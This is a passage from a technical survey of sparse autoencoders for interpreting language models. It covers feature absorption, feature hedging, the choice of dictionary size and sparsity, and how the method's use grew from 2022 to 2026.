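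A reader tried this on the MLP output of a one-layer model, with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, and the average number of active latents rose from about 17 to about 18. The result slightly favours Till's explanation, but it was a quick experiment with one model, and the new latents could score well without being any closer to the model's own features. Another reader found that the directions in one of Bloom's autoencoders for GPT-2 small were much more similar to one another than random directions, which again fits both explanations.

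In a reply, one commenter accepted the argument but disputed how much it matters. With unlimited latents and data, an autoencoder could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent if it had a separate latent for every case. That dictionary would be useless because it would discard all the structure the cases share. Low error and high sparsity are therefore not the ultimate goals, though they may be good enough guides at practical sizes. The commenter also preferred too much splitting to too little, because a researcher can still trace how a model computes something when a feature is split, whereas a polysemantic latent mixes unrelated features. This view doesn't resolve Till's concern about rare features, since a feature without its own latent may not appear in any combination of latents either.

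### Stitching dictionaries together

By early 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) had tested more directly what the extra latents in a large dictionary contribute. It examined whether sparse autoencoders find a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further, using one new technique to test whether dictionaries are complete and another to test whether their latents are atomic.

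Stitching tests completeness by moving latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some latents improve the smaller autoencoder when added to it, which indicates that they carry information it lacked. Leask calls these novel latents. Others, called reconstruction latents, behave much like latents the smaller autoencoder already has and can replace them.

Some latents from the larger dictionary must replace latents in the smaller one instead of joining them, because otherwise the reconstruction would count the same feature twice. Suppose a feature is present with strength 2 and both dictionaries have a latent for it. If both latents fire, the reconstruction contains the feature with strength 4, and the squared error rises from 0 to 4. If the larger dictionary's latent replaces the smaller one's, the error stays at 0. A latent for a feature that the smaller dictionary lacks can join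 without replacing anything.

*Stitching SAEs of different sizes* applied the same idea to the residual streams of GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M. The dictionaries for GPT-2 ranged from 768 latents, one for each dimension of the activation, to nearly 100,000.

Some of the latents that a larger dictionary adds give finer detail, but others are novel, so smaller dictionaries are incomplete. This counts against part of Anthropic's conjecture, which held that a small dictionary captures approximately the same information as a large one in less detail.

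Leask tested whether latents are atomic by training a second sparse autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the dictionary directions of the first. Each training example is the direction of one latent instead of the activation for one token. If a dictionary contains many latents for red things and many for triangles, a meta-SAE can use fewer active latents by learning "red" and "triangle" and reconstructing the direction for "red triangle" as the sum of 0.71 times each.

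Latents often broke down into combinations that corresponded to latents from a smaller autoencoder. Larger dictionaries add features that smaller ones lack, but they also add latents that are combinations of simpler parts, so they do not simply approach a list of indivisible features.

This decomposition is expected under Till's argument, but it does not prove that the language model stores the parts separately. Any group of similar directions can be approximated by a shared direction plus smaller differences, and related features have similar directions under Anthropic's explanation too. A meta-SAE also has its own sparsity constraint, so its latents could be composites as well. The decomposition shows that the original latents are not the simplest available description of the dictionary, but finding out which description the model uses would require examining its computation.

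### Whether a dictionary has a correct size

In December 2022, the Conjecture team treated the right dictionary size as something to discover. Bricken and colleagues were already less certain in October 2023 that a right size existed. They thought there might be a true number of features in some versions of the theory, though an autoencoder could be useful without matching it exactly. In other versions, the number of features might not be well defined.

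One reason might be that some features are not single directions but continuous families of related directions, which Bricken and colleagues called feature manifolds. They suggested that these might account for the continued splitting. Suppose a model represents some property by a position on a circle of radius 1, and the autoencoder covers the circle with evenly spaced latents that fire one at a time. The squared error is at most 0.067 with 12 latents, 0.017 with 24, and 0.004 with 48. Each doubling splits every latent in two and reduces the error, but there is no correct number of latents.

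The interpretability company Goodfire explored this possibility in *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* by training a sparse autoencoder on synthetic data containing shapes such as spheres, doughnuts and Möbius strips. Only a group of latents can represent a whole curved shape. On this view, split latents may be good evidence about the model if researchers interpret them as a group, but misleading if they treat each one as a separate concept.

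Leask concludes that researchers should either look for other ways to find canonical units or choose the dictionary size that suits their task. A small dictionary may be enough to tell mathematics from other text, but someone studying why a model predicts "quotient" instead of "dataset" needs a larger one. Bricken and colleagues had recommended using a small dictionary to find the broad categories of a model's behaviour and a larger one to examine the details. That works best if the broad latents keep their meaning as the dictionary grows, but a general latent can remain after the split and stop firing on some of the cases it appears to cover.

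## Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a more specific latent takes over some of a general latent's cases, and the general latent stops firing on them. The texts that still activate the general latent all fit its label, so researchers who look only at those texts never see the ones it misses.

*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a forum post from the group that named the defect, compares two things that can happen to a latent for tokens starting with L. It may split into a latent for "L" and a latent for "l", which together still cover all those tokens. Or it may fire on all tokens starting with L except a few, such as "lion", while a latent for "lion" represents both the word's meaning and its first letter. A word list makes exceptions to a spelling rule easy to find, but nobody has such a list for deception, so a monitor that relies on one latent could have gaps its users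 don't know about.

### Why a gap lowers the loss

Suppose a parent feature occurs alone on 30% of tokens and together with a child feature on another 10%. The child never occurs without the parent, just as a token can't be the word "short" without starting with S. Both features have strength 1, and their directions p and c are perpendicular unit vectors.

An autoencoder with two latents can give each feature its own latent. It can also give the child's latent the dictionary direction (p + c)/√2, which includes the parent, and use this encoder:

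parent latent = ReLU(p·x − c·x)

child latent = ReLU(√2 c·x)

When the parent feature occurs alone, the parent latent is 1 and the child latent is 0. When both features are present, the parent latent is 1 − 1 = 0 and the child latent is √2. The reconstruction is then √2 × (p + c)/√2 = p + c, which is exact.

| Dictionary | Parent alone (30% of tokens) | Parent and child (10% of tokens) | Expected L0 | Expected sum of latent activations |
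|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | Parent latent at 1 | Both latents at 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Absorption | Parent latent at 1 | Child latent at 1.41 | 0.4 | 0.44 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is lower with absorption. The "red triangle" latent in Till's argument took a place in the dictionary that could have gone to a rare feature. Absorption needs no extra latent, because the child feature never occurs without the parent, so the child's latent can represent both.

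Chanin and colleagues tested this with four features in 50 dimensions, one active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them. When one of the rarer features occurred only alongside the common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present. In the sample activations that *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* gives for this experiment, the rarer feature's latent fires at 1.42, or about √2.

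The post also relaxes the assumptions. If the parent's strength varies a little, its latent may fire weakly instead of going silent when the child is present. In one example, it fired at 1.14 on the parent alone and at 0.20 when both were present. The researchers called this partial absorption. The child latent cannot adjust the strengths of the two features separately, so the parent latent adds back some of the parent's direction. In another run, the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time. The parent latent still fired at reduced strength when both were present, but it went silent when the researchers quadrupled the L1 penalty.

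According to the post, such relationships are everywhere; for example, dogs are animals and 3 is a number. If so, absorption should affect many latents. The next question is how often it occurs in autoencoders trained on real models.

### The first-letter test

Chanin and colleagues published the first measurements of feature absorption on 22 September 2024. They chose to test for a token's first letter because the correct answer is known for every token. They gave the language model Gemma-2-2B prompts with several worked examples followed by a new word, and recorded the residual stream activation at that word.

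As a baseline, they trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens and tested it on the rest. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, and its weights define a direction. For each letter, they then found the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. They did this for all the Gemma Scope residual stream autoencoders with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, which cover every layer and a wide range of L0.

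They scored each latent as a classifier. Precision (P) is the share of a latent's activations that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of cases with the target property on which it fires. The F1 score combines them as 2PR/(P + R). A latent that fires on 70 of 100 words starting with S and on 10 other words has a precision of 0.875, a recall of 0.70 and an F1 score of 0.78.

No autoencoder matched the probes. That alone is weak evidence of a defect, because the probes were trained on the correct answers and the autoencoders were not. The pattern of errors is stronger evidence. Autoencoders with a low L0 tended to have latents with high precision and low recall, while those with a high L0 tended to have latents with low precision and high recall. Average F1 scores were highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but the best L0 varied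 by letter.

#### The word "short"

In one layer 3 autoencoder, a latent for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", although the probe classified that token correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for variants of the word "short" fired instead.

The dictionary direction of the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the latent fired about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent usually did, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. The researchers set each latent's activation to zero in turn and measured the effect on the model's answer. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect, but removing only the part of it that did not point along the probe had almost no effect. The model was therefore getting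 the first letter from the small part that pointed along the probe.

#### Measuring the absorption rate

To count such cases automatically, the researchers used the following procedure for each letter:

1. Find the latents that together classify the letter. Start with the best one and add another as long as it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This allows for ordinary splitting, such as separate latents for "L" and "l".
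2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires. If there are more than 200, take a random sample.
3. Estimate how much setting each latent to zero would lower the score of the correct letter relative to the average score of the other 25.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1 and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

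The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens the probe classifies correctly. For example, the probe might classify 1,000 tokens correctly, of which the letter's latents miss 150. If 60 of those 150 meet the last condition, the rate is 6%, and the other 90 misses remain unexplained.

The measure probably underestimates absorption, since it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, but report that a wide range of values would work about as well. The procedure works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, whose 26 layers are numbered from zero. By about layer 18, the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will give the answer, so changing the original token no longer affects that answer.

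Every autoencoder tested showed absorption. Rates differed widely between letters and between autoencoders. In the paper's plots, the scale for individual autoencoders runs to 80% for M but to 20% for Z. Rates followed no obvious pattern across layers, but they were higher in wider autoencoders and in those with a lower L0.

Changing the dictionary size or sparsity did not solve the problem. A smaller dictionary reduces absorption but leaves out more features, and a higher L0 reduces it but lowers precision. The additional specific latents in a larger dictionary take cases away from the general ones, which contradicts the expectation that a larger dictionary should represent the model more faithfully.

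In a related experiment, the researchers tried to change the first letter the model gives for a word. They set the latent for the correct letter to zero and raised the latent for another letter to its usual strength. With the best autoencoders this worked well on average, but it worked completely on some tokens and not at all on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because turning off the main latent has no effect on a word whose first letter is stored in another latent.

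#### From the first version to the conference paper

The first version already contained the "short" example and the measurements on Gemma Scope, but not the toy models. The follow-up post describes the cause as a hypothesis the team had not proved. A 2024 workshop version suggests a more fundamental problem with promoting sparsity when features occur together. The 2025 conference version states that optimising for sparsity causes absorption whenever features form a hierarchy.

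Two additions support the stronger wording. The first is the set of toy models, with a proof that absorption lowers the loss when features form a hierarchy. For the second, the researchers trained L1 autoencoders on early layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK autoencoders on Llama, and found absorption in all three groups. Absorption is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to Gemma Scope. However, they tested only a few autoencoders of these designs, so the evidence on how absorption rates vary with size and sparsity still comes from Gemma Scope.

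### Two sightings in 2023

Both of the 2023 papers that popularised sparse autoencoders describe a latent that does not activate in some of the cases it seems to cover. Either example should count as absorption only if the model uses the general feature on the skipped tokens, the general latent is inactive there, and a more specific latent supplies the missing direction.

#### The apostrophe latent

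Cunningham and colleagues pointed out that their latent did not activate on the apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't", but that other latents did. They offered no further explanation and did not treat the omission as a fault.

This looks like ordinary splitting. The latent mainly predicts an "s", so a better label would be "apostrophe before an s", and under that label it should not fire in "don't". The researchers had no separate evidence that the model uses a general apostrophe feature in "don't", and they did not test whether the latents for other contexts carry one.

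The autoencoder's tied weights, meaning that its encoder and decoder share the same weights, also make the standard form of absorption unlikely. In the toy case, the parent latent needs −c in its encoder to stay inactive when the child is present. With tied weights, −c would also appear in the latent's dictionary direction and worsen the reconstruction whenever the parent occurs alone. Related faults can still occur in a tied autoencoder.

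#### The Arabic-script latent

The latent for Arabic script in *Towards Monosemanticity* is a stronger candidate. In a random sample of texts, it failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". Bricken and colleagues noticed that another latent specific to Arabic script fired in exactly those places. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character into several tokens, the main latent fires only on the last token, and a third latent fires on the first.

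The paper attributed such "gaps" to other latents and referred readers to its discussion of feature splitting. On this account, several latents together represent Arabic script, as three do for base64. The researchers wanted to show that the latent is usually active when Arabic script is present, and they reported a correlation of 0.74 between its activity and an independent score for Arabic script over 40 million tokens. They called this substantial, but gave more weight to showing that the latent rarely fires on anything else, because they wanted to rule out polysemantic latents.

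The prefix "al-" is in Arabic script, so a latent labeled "Arabic script" should fire on it. The autoencoder had separate encoder and decoder weights, which allow absorption. Its Arabic latents also have similar directions, as they would if the latent that fires on "al-" included a general Arabic direction. But the paper's own theory of splitting also predicts similar directions, and nobody had shown that the "al-" latent supplies the missing information about script. The later test would require training a probe for Arabic script, removing the probe's direction from the "al-" latent, and checking whether the model's predictions on "al-" still depend on that latent.

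The Arabic case is therefore probably absorption, and the apostrophe case probably is not. The first description of a symptom thus dates from 4 October 2023, in a paper that explained it as harmless. Till's February 2024 argument supplied the mechanism, with a "red" latent that does not activate on red triangles. According to Chanin and colleagues, Anthropic's July 2024 update also reported that latents missed more cases than expected, but the reasons remained poorly understood. Chanin and colleagues' September 2024 paper was the first to name absorption, measure it and treat it as a defect.

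### Tied weights as a remedy

In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, tying the encoder and decoder weights removed absorption entirely. Tying them also worked with ten features in nine dimensions, where the features' directions have to overlap, though the reconstruction was no longer perfect.

Readers pointed out that researchers had once used tied weights and given them up. One argument for separate weights was that they let the encoder and decoder learn different directions, which seemed to help the autoencoder distinguish similar features. The post's author replied that absorption also produces this difference, so this difference doesn't show that the latents are better. Another reader said that tied autoencoders are much less sparse on real models, and that latents found with separate weights are mostly interpretable and useful. The author answered that some of a model's features,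 such as "noun", may not be sparse at all, in which case forcing them to be sparse would be a mistake.

*Broken Latents*, a later post from the same group, reports that tied autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B still seemed to have absorption or something like it. The researchers found a possible reason in toy models. Tied weights worked when the autoencoder had at least as many latents as there were features. With five latents for 20 features, two latents that should each have matched one child feature also encoded part of their shared parent feature, which had no latent of its own. Autoencoders for language models are probably in the same position, since nobody expects them to have a latent for every feature.

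The post reported that the activations of these mixed latents have several peaks, with one at high values for the child and one at low values for the parent alone. A new loss term that penalised weak activations restored the correct features in most of the toy examples. The researchers could not get it to work well on real language models, possibly because the peaks overlap there.

Autoencoders with separate weights had problems when they had too many latents. One with eight latents for four independent features used a spare latent for a combination of two features and turned off their individual latents when both were present. An unused latent is enough for this to happen, even without a hierarchy among the features.

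### Matryoshka autoencoders and feature hedging

A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several smaller dictionaries within a larger one. The first few latents must reconstruct the activation by themselves, as must a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. Training minimizes the sum of the errors of all these reconstructions. This is meant to make the early latents learn general features without leaving any cases to later, more specific latents.

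In the toy case above, suppose the smallest group contains only the parent latent. If that latent does not activate when the child is present, the group's reconstruction misses both features on 10% of tokens, with a squared error of 2 instead of 1. This adds 0.1 to the average loss. Absorption reduces the penalty by only about 0.06λ, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above about 1.7.

But the best single latent includes some of the child as well as the parent, because the child is present on a quarter of the tokens where the parent is. Ignoring the penalty and the constant term in the autoencoder's formula, the single direction that reconstructs the activations in this example with the lowest error is about 0.96p + 0.29c, where c is the child's direction. Its average squared error is 0.07, compared with 0.10 for p alone.

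*Broken Latents* found the same effect in an experiment with a parent, two children and an unrelated feature. With or without tied weights, an autoencoder with one latent merged the parent with both children and left out the unrelated feature. The post concludes that Matryoshka autoencoders are promising but should not be expected to solve the problem completely. The mixing should be milder if the parent occurs much more often alone than with any one child, but nobody knows how often that is true in language models.

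Researchers now call this kind of mixing feature hedging. It happens when an autoencoder with too few latents uses correlations between features to lower its reconstruction error. Hedging comes from the pressure for accuracy and adds unrelated content to a latent, whereas absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity and leaves a gap in the parent latent. A wider dictionary can reduce hedging by giving more features their own latents, but absorption increases with width in the Gemma Scope results.

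### Too few active latents

The number of active latents, or L0, is also limited. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied what happens when L0 is lower than the number of features actually active. They used a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents across a batch, so L0 can be a fraction.

In their smallest example, five features were each active 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. An autoencoder trained with that L0 learned all five. They then started another autoencoder from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution. Its latents took in part of any feature that tended to occur with their own, and a negative part of any feature that tended not to. The authors expect negative parts to be especially common in language models, since most topics rarely occur together. For example, a latent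 for French poetry could contain a negative amount of the "Harry Potter" feature.

A larger example had 50 features, about 11 of them active at a time. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the true features. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained autoencoders explained more than twice as much variance as those built from the true features, even though their latents barely resembled those features.

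This undermines a standard way of comparing designs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lowest error at a given L0. If a training method found a model's true features but used too low an L0, that comparison would favour a worse dictionary. Absorption creates the same problem in the two-latent example. With an average of 0.4 active latents, the absorbing dictionary reconstructs the input perfectly, while the correct one has to leave something out.

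Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of it in the dictionary. On any given token, most latents should be inactive, and an inactive latent that matches one feature should have a dictionary direction nearly at right angles to the activation. If the direction contains parts of many features, its dot product with the activation will often be larger. They ranked these dot products from largest to smallest and looked at one ranked well past the expected number of active latents. In the 50-feature example, this value was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

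On Gemma-2-2B, the L0 that this method selected coincided with the best results on sparse probing, a test of how well a few latents classify known properties. The paper concludes that most commonly used autoencoders have too low an L0. This agrees with the first-letter test, where absorption rates were higher at low L0. It is harder to reconcile with that study's finding that the best L0 depends on the letter, which led its authors to caution against choosing one optimal value. Even at the right L0, a dictionary with too few latents would still be prone to hedging.

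### Measurements and theory in 2026

Later measurements replaced the slow step of setting latents to zero with a calculation that works at every layer. SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, includes an absorption score of this kind. Let q be the direction of the probe for a letter. The share of the probe's signal that latent i supplies is

shareᵢ = fᵢ(dᵢ·q) / (x·q)

where fᵢ is the latent's activation and dᵢ its dictionary direction. In the toy case, with q = p and both features present, the child latent's share is 1.41 × 0.71 / 1, or 100%.

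*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses two scores based on such shares. Full absorption requires the letter's main latents to be inactive and one other latent to supply at least 40% of the signal. Mean absorption also counts partial absorption, which the original measure missed, where the main latents fire too weakly and other latents make up the difference. However, a latent can point along the probe without affecting the model's answer, and the original test checked for that effect directly. The paper also extends the test from first letters to families of related concepts, where absorption would matter more to someone studying what a model knows.

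The term "absorption" has become less precise. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the collapse of specific features into a shared general direction, as when a single fruit latent replaces separate latents for apple, banana and pear. This is the reverse of the first-letter test, in which the specific latent fires and the general one does not.

Zhang and colleagues derive when this collapse lowers the loss, using a penalty λ for each active latent instead of an L1 penalty. With k specific features active, separate latents cost λk. A single general latent costs λ but leaves a squared error of α² for each specific feature, where α is the size of the detail that the general direction misses. The general latent is cheaper when λ is above

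λ_c = α²k / (k − 1)

With three active features and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. The formula predicted the transition to within 15% in all 30 synthetic-data settings the researchers tested. The collapse happens only when the penalty is strong enough, because it loses detail. The absorption that Chanin and colleagues described loses no detail in the ideal case, so even a very weak penalty favours it.

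## How the use of sparse autoencoders grew from 2022 to 2026

Chanin and colleagues named feature absorption on 22 September 2024, near the end of the busiest quarter for posts about sparse autoencoders on LessWrong, the web forum where Conjecture had published its report. By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all trained sparse autoencoders on large models. Whether a warning came early or late depends on when the field adopted sparse autoencoders, which is harder to date than the first reports of their defects. Researchers committed time, companies computing power and investors money on different schedules, and after March 2025 these indicators moved in different directions.

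### Replications and the two papers of 2023

Conjecture kept the code behind its December 2022 report private, so anyone building on the work had to write their own. LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, a hand-tagged list of forum posts, dates the first public replication to 2 June 2023. That replication covered only the experiments on artificial data, and its code was public. By then Trenton Bricken had also replicated Conjecture's work at Anthropic, at least four months before the company published *Towards Monosemanticity*, with him as first author.

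A replication on small transformers followed on 16 June. In July, Logan Riggs reported over 600 apparently interpretable features in a small language model, and Hoagy Cunningham reported that sparse coding scored higher than the alternatives on automated interpretability. Both co-wrote the September paper.

Work on sparse autoencoders went from a forum project to a research programme at Anthropic with Bricken and colleagues' paper of 4 October 2023. That paper studied only a very small model. Anthropic now wanted to do the same for large models and considered the remaining obstacle to be mainly engineering.

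Outsiders followed quickly. Neel Nanda posted his open-source replication within three weeks, Callum McDougall published teaching exercises on 29 November, and Samuel Marks released a set of trained dictionaries and the code to train them on 5 December. By the end of the year, newcomers could learn the method from exercises and start work with dictionaries that others had trained.

### Public dictionaries and what they cost

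On 2 February 2024, Joseph Bloom released dictionaries for every layer of the residual stream of GPT-2 small. His training code grew into SAELens, an open-source library for training and loading sparse autoencoders. Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up a latent and the texts that activate it, announced its platform for this research on 25 March. But GPT-2 small was already five years old, and a full set of dictionaries for a current model was too expensive for most researchers outside industry.

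Google DeepMind tried to remove that obstacle with Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders that later studies of dark matter and absorption relied on. The company offered early access on 19 July 2024 and published the details in August. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 sparse autoencoders with over 30 million latents in total, or more than 2,000 autoencoders if versions with different sparsity are counted separately. The autoencoders cover the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but only three of the 46 layers of the 27B model.

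The whole project used over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, mostly because it trained so many autoencoders. Processing a batch of 4,096 activations for an autoencoder with 131,000 latents took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, training on eight billion activations takes about 24 hours.

It also needed about 20 pebibytes of storage for saved activations. A residual stream activation in Gemma 2 9B consists of 3,584 four-byte numbers, so eight billion activations from one layer fill about 100 tebibytes, roughly 1/200 of the total. Keeping the activations on disk for weeks was still at least ten times cheaper than rerunning the language model each time someone wanted to retrain a dictionary.

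Christopher Potts (2026), in *Methodological disaster zone*, estimates what the computation cost. He takes 20% of GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ operations, assumes chips that perform 10¹⁴ operations per second, and gets 175,000 chip-hours. At $1.20 to $2.00 an hour, the cost is $210,000 to $350,000. The real cost was probably higher, because the estimate leaves out storage and running Gemma to produce the activations, and Potts concedes that his assumed speed may be too high. Few university groups could afford this, though a large AI company easily could.

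In October 2024, Llama Scope provided a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta. The two collections let researchers study fairly modern models without training their own sparse autoencoders. The release dates don't show how many researchers used the collections.

### Training runs on production models

Outsiders can see work on proprietary models only when a company chooses to publish it. Templeton and colleagues published their results on Claude 3 Sonnet on 21 May 2024. Their largest dictionary had 256 times as many latents as the largest in Anthropic's October paper. Processing each activation probably took at least 256 times as much computation, because the computation grows in proportion to both the number of latents and the length of the activation. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published their autoencoder for GPT-4 on 6 June.

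According to Potts, people identified the whole field of interpretability with sparse autoencoders from roughly 23 May 2024 to 26 March 2025. On that first date, Anthropic let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up. Potts recalls meeting junior researchers during this period who thought no other approach was conceivable. In August 2024, he publicly called the field's convergence on sparse autoencoders premature.

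Potts, a critic of the method, helped create AxBench, a benchmark on which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines. But supporters also describe this concentration of effort. In *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed*, a collection of answers about developments since September 2023, Nanda calls sparse autoencoders "a really big deal" in mechanistic interpretability. In *Sparse Autoencoders*, a talk at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference, Nanda (2024) described them as a big focus of recent work and set out to assess their biggest problems.

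*EIS XIII* (2024), a forum post written on the day the Claude 3 Sonnet paper appeared, accused Anthropic of overselling its results.

Publication dates lag behind the decisions to invest in the research. Anthropic was already discussing dead latents in "very large" autoencoders in its January 2024 notes, four months before it published any autoencoders trained on a production model. It was therefore spending heavily on scaling before outsiders could see the results, though the amount is not public.

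### Posts and papers

The forum list, which contains 177 posts up to April 2026, gives the most detailed dates for research activity. For a rough count of formal research, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) collected 199 records in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, merged duplicates, and kept 138 studies of sparse autoencoders in language processing.

| Year | Forum posts, Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Forum posts in year | Studies in the 2026 survey |
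|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2023 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 24 | 39 | 24 | 105 | 18 |
| 2025 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 42 | 53 |
| 2026 | 7 | 3 (April only) | – | – | 10 | 66 (to 12 October) |

Forum posts peaked in the third quarter of 2024 and had fallen by more than half by the first quarter of 2025. Google DeepMind announced its change of priorities on 26 March, near the end of that quarter, so the announcement cannot have started the decline. There were 60% fewer posts in 2025 than in 2024, while the number of studies in the survey almost tripled.

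Part of the difference comes from how the survey assigns dates. It counts a study in the year of the version it cites, which is often the conference paper rather than the first preprint. For example, it lists OpenAI's June 2024 paper under 2025. Work done at the height of the enthusiasm therefore appears a year or more later. Lamsiyah and colleagues also searched mainly for publications from 2024 to 2026, and they warn against treating their yearly totals as a growth curve.

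Delay cannot fully explain this, because the survey includes new preprints from August and September 2026. The subjects also changed, with speech or multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) the main focus of only one of the 53 studies from 2025 but 11 of the 66 from 2026. The method was spreading to new users while interest in it fell on the forum where it had started.

The forum list also has errors. It omits Huben's June 2023 post on matched and unmatched latents and Google DeepMind's announcement of Gemma Scope 2. It counts the summary and full text of one progress report as separate posts, and it includes a post arguing that language models are probably not conscious. Errors this small matter in quarters with six posts, but they cannot explain the rise to 39 or the later fall.

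Academic databases, which index journals and proceedings, miss far more of the method's growth. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a Web of Science search for "mechanistic interpretability" returned three publications for 2022, nine for 2023 and 23 for 2024. In 2024, the forum had more than four times as many posts on sparse autoencoders alone.

A quarterly count of arXiv preprints with "sparse autoencoder" in the title or abstract would fall between these extremes, but nobody seems to have published one. It would miss some early work that used only the terms "sparse coding" or "dictionary learning". It would also include older research, since Potts traces sparse autoencoders to course notes from 2011 and their use on word vectors to 2017.

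The number of studies could rise while their share of machine learning research stayed flat or fell. If studies kept appearing at the same rate after 12 October, the survey's total for 2026 would reach about 85, or 60% more than in 2025. But Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Statistics* shows that submissions to ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, rose 70%, from 11,672 for the 2025 meeting to 19,814 for the 2026 one.

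### Money and staff

The clearest record of outside investment comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company founded in June 2024, a few weeks after the Claude 3 Sonnet paper. According to Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire*, the company raised $7 million in seed funding that August. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* reports a second round of $50 million in April 2025, with Anthropic among the investors. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reports a third round of $150 million on 5 February 2026, which valued the company at $1.25 billion.

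Of this $207 million, $200 million arrived after Google DeepMind had lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders. Goodfire works on interpretability in general, so the money was not specifically for sparse autoencoders. Longterm Wiki describes a shift towards using interpretability to guide how models are trained. The funding shows that investors remained confident in the wider field after enthusiasm for its best-known method had faded.

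Staff numbers are a more direct measure of work on the method. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, part of a survey of AI safety research in 2025, estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time people worked on it. It lists more than 40 outputs and five critiques, one of them titled "The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising". The estimate also covers related methods, and without comparable figures for 2023 or 2024, it doesn't show whether the number was rising or falling.

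### After March 2025

On 26 March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was deprioritising research on sparse autoencoders. In the same month, Anthropic published its work on circuit tracing, which relied on a related network called a transcoder. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activation it is given. Potts describes Anthropic's work as apparently leaving sparse autoencoders behind.

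How far the use of sparse autoencoders declined depends partly on whether transcoders count. Transcoders are used to study what a layer computes rather than what an activation contains, but they share the architecture and much of the training of sparse autoencoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) uses public transcoders for Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3. Some come from Gemma Scope 2, which also contains ordinary sparse autoencoders.

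Gemma Scope 2 is good evidence that Google DeepMind did not abandon sparse autoencoders when it made them a lower priority. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-12B* page dates the collection to December 2025, nine months after the change in priority was announced. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that fundamental research on such tools remained a low priority but that the team hoped the collection would be useful to others. It is more comprehensive than the first Gemma Scope, covering every layer of all ten Gemma 3 models, up to the 27-billion-parameter one, and giving as much attention to the chat versions as to the base models. The team also used a version of the Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption.

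Others continued to build such collections in 2026. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), released in May, provides sparse autoencoders for several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and presents the autoencoders as tools for developing models as well as interpreting them. In June, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tested Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope, selected as tools that practitioners use. Their selection is better evidence of use than a release date, though it is the judgement of one research team.

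In *A Review of NLP Advances at ICLR 2026*, Ferreira, Posselt and Galvão Filho name sparse autoencoders as one of two themes that attracted particular attention at the conference. But they discuss only two studies of them, and the conference accepted 5,340 papers, so their review is weak evidence of how common the method was.

By late 2026, sparse autoencoders were no longer the main research programme at the companies that had done most to promote them, but they had become a standard tool for many other researchers, who could download far better dictionaries than anyone had in 2024.

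### Two thresholds for major investment

| Date | Milestone | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2022 | Conjecture's interim report | Artificial data; six-layer model |
| 2 and 16 June 2023 | First public replications | Artificial data; small transformers |
| 15 September 2023 | Paper by Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M |
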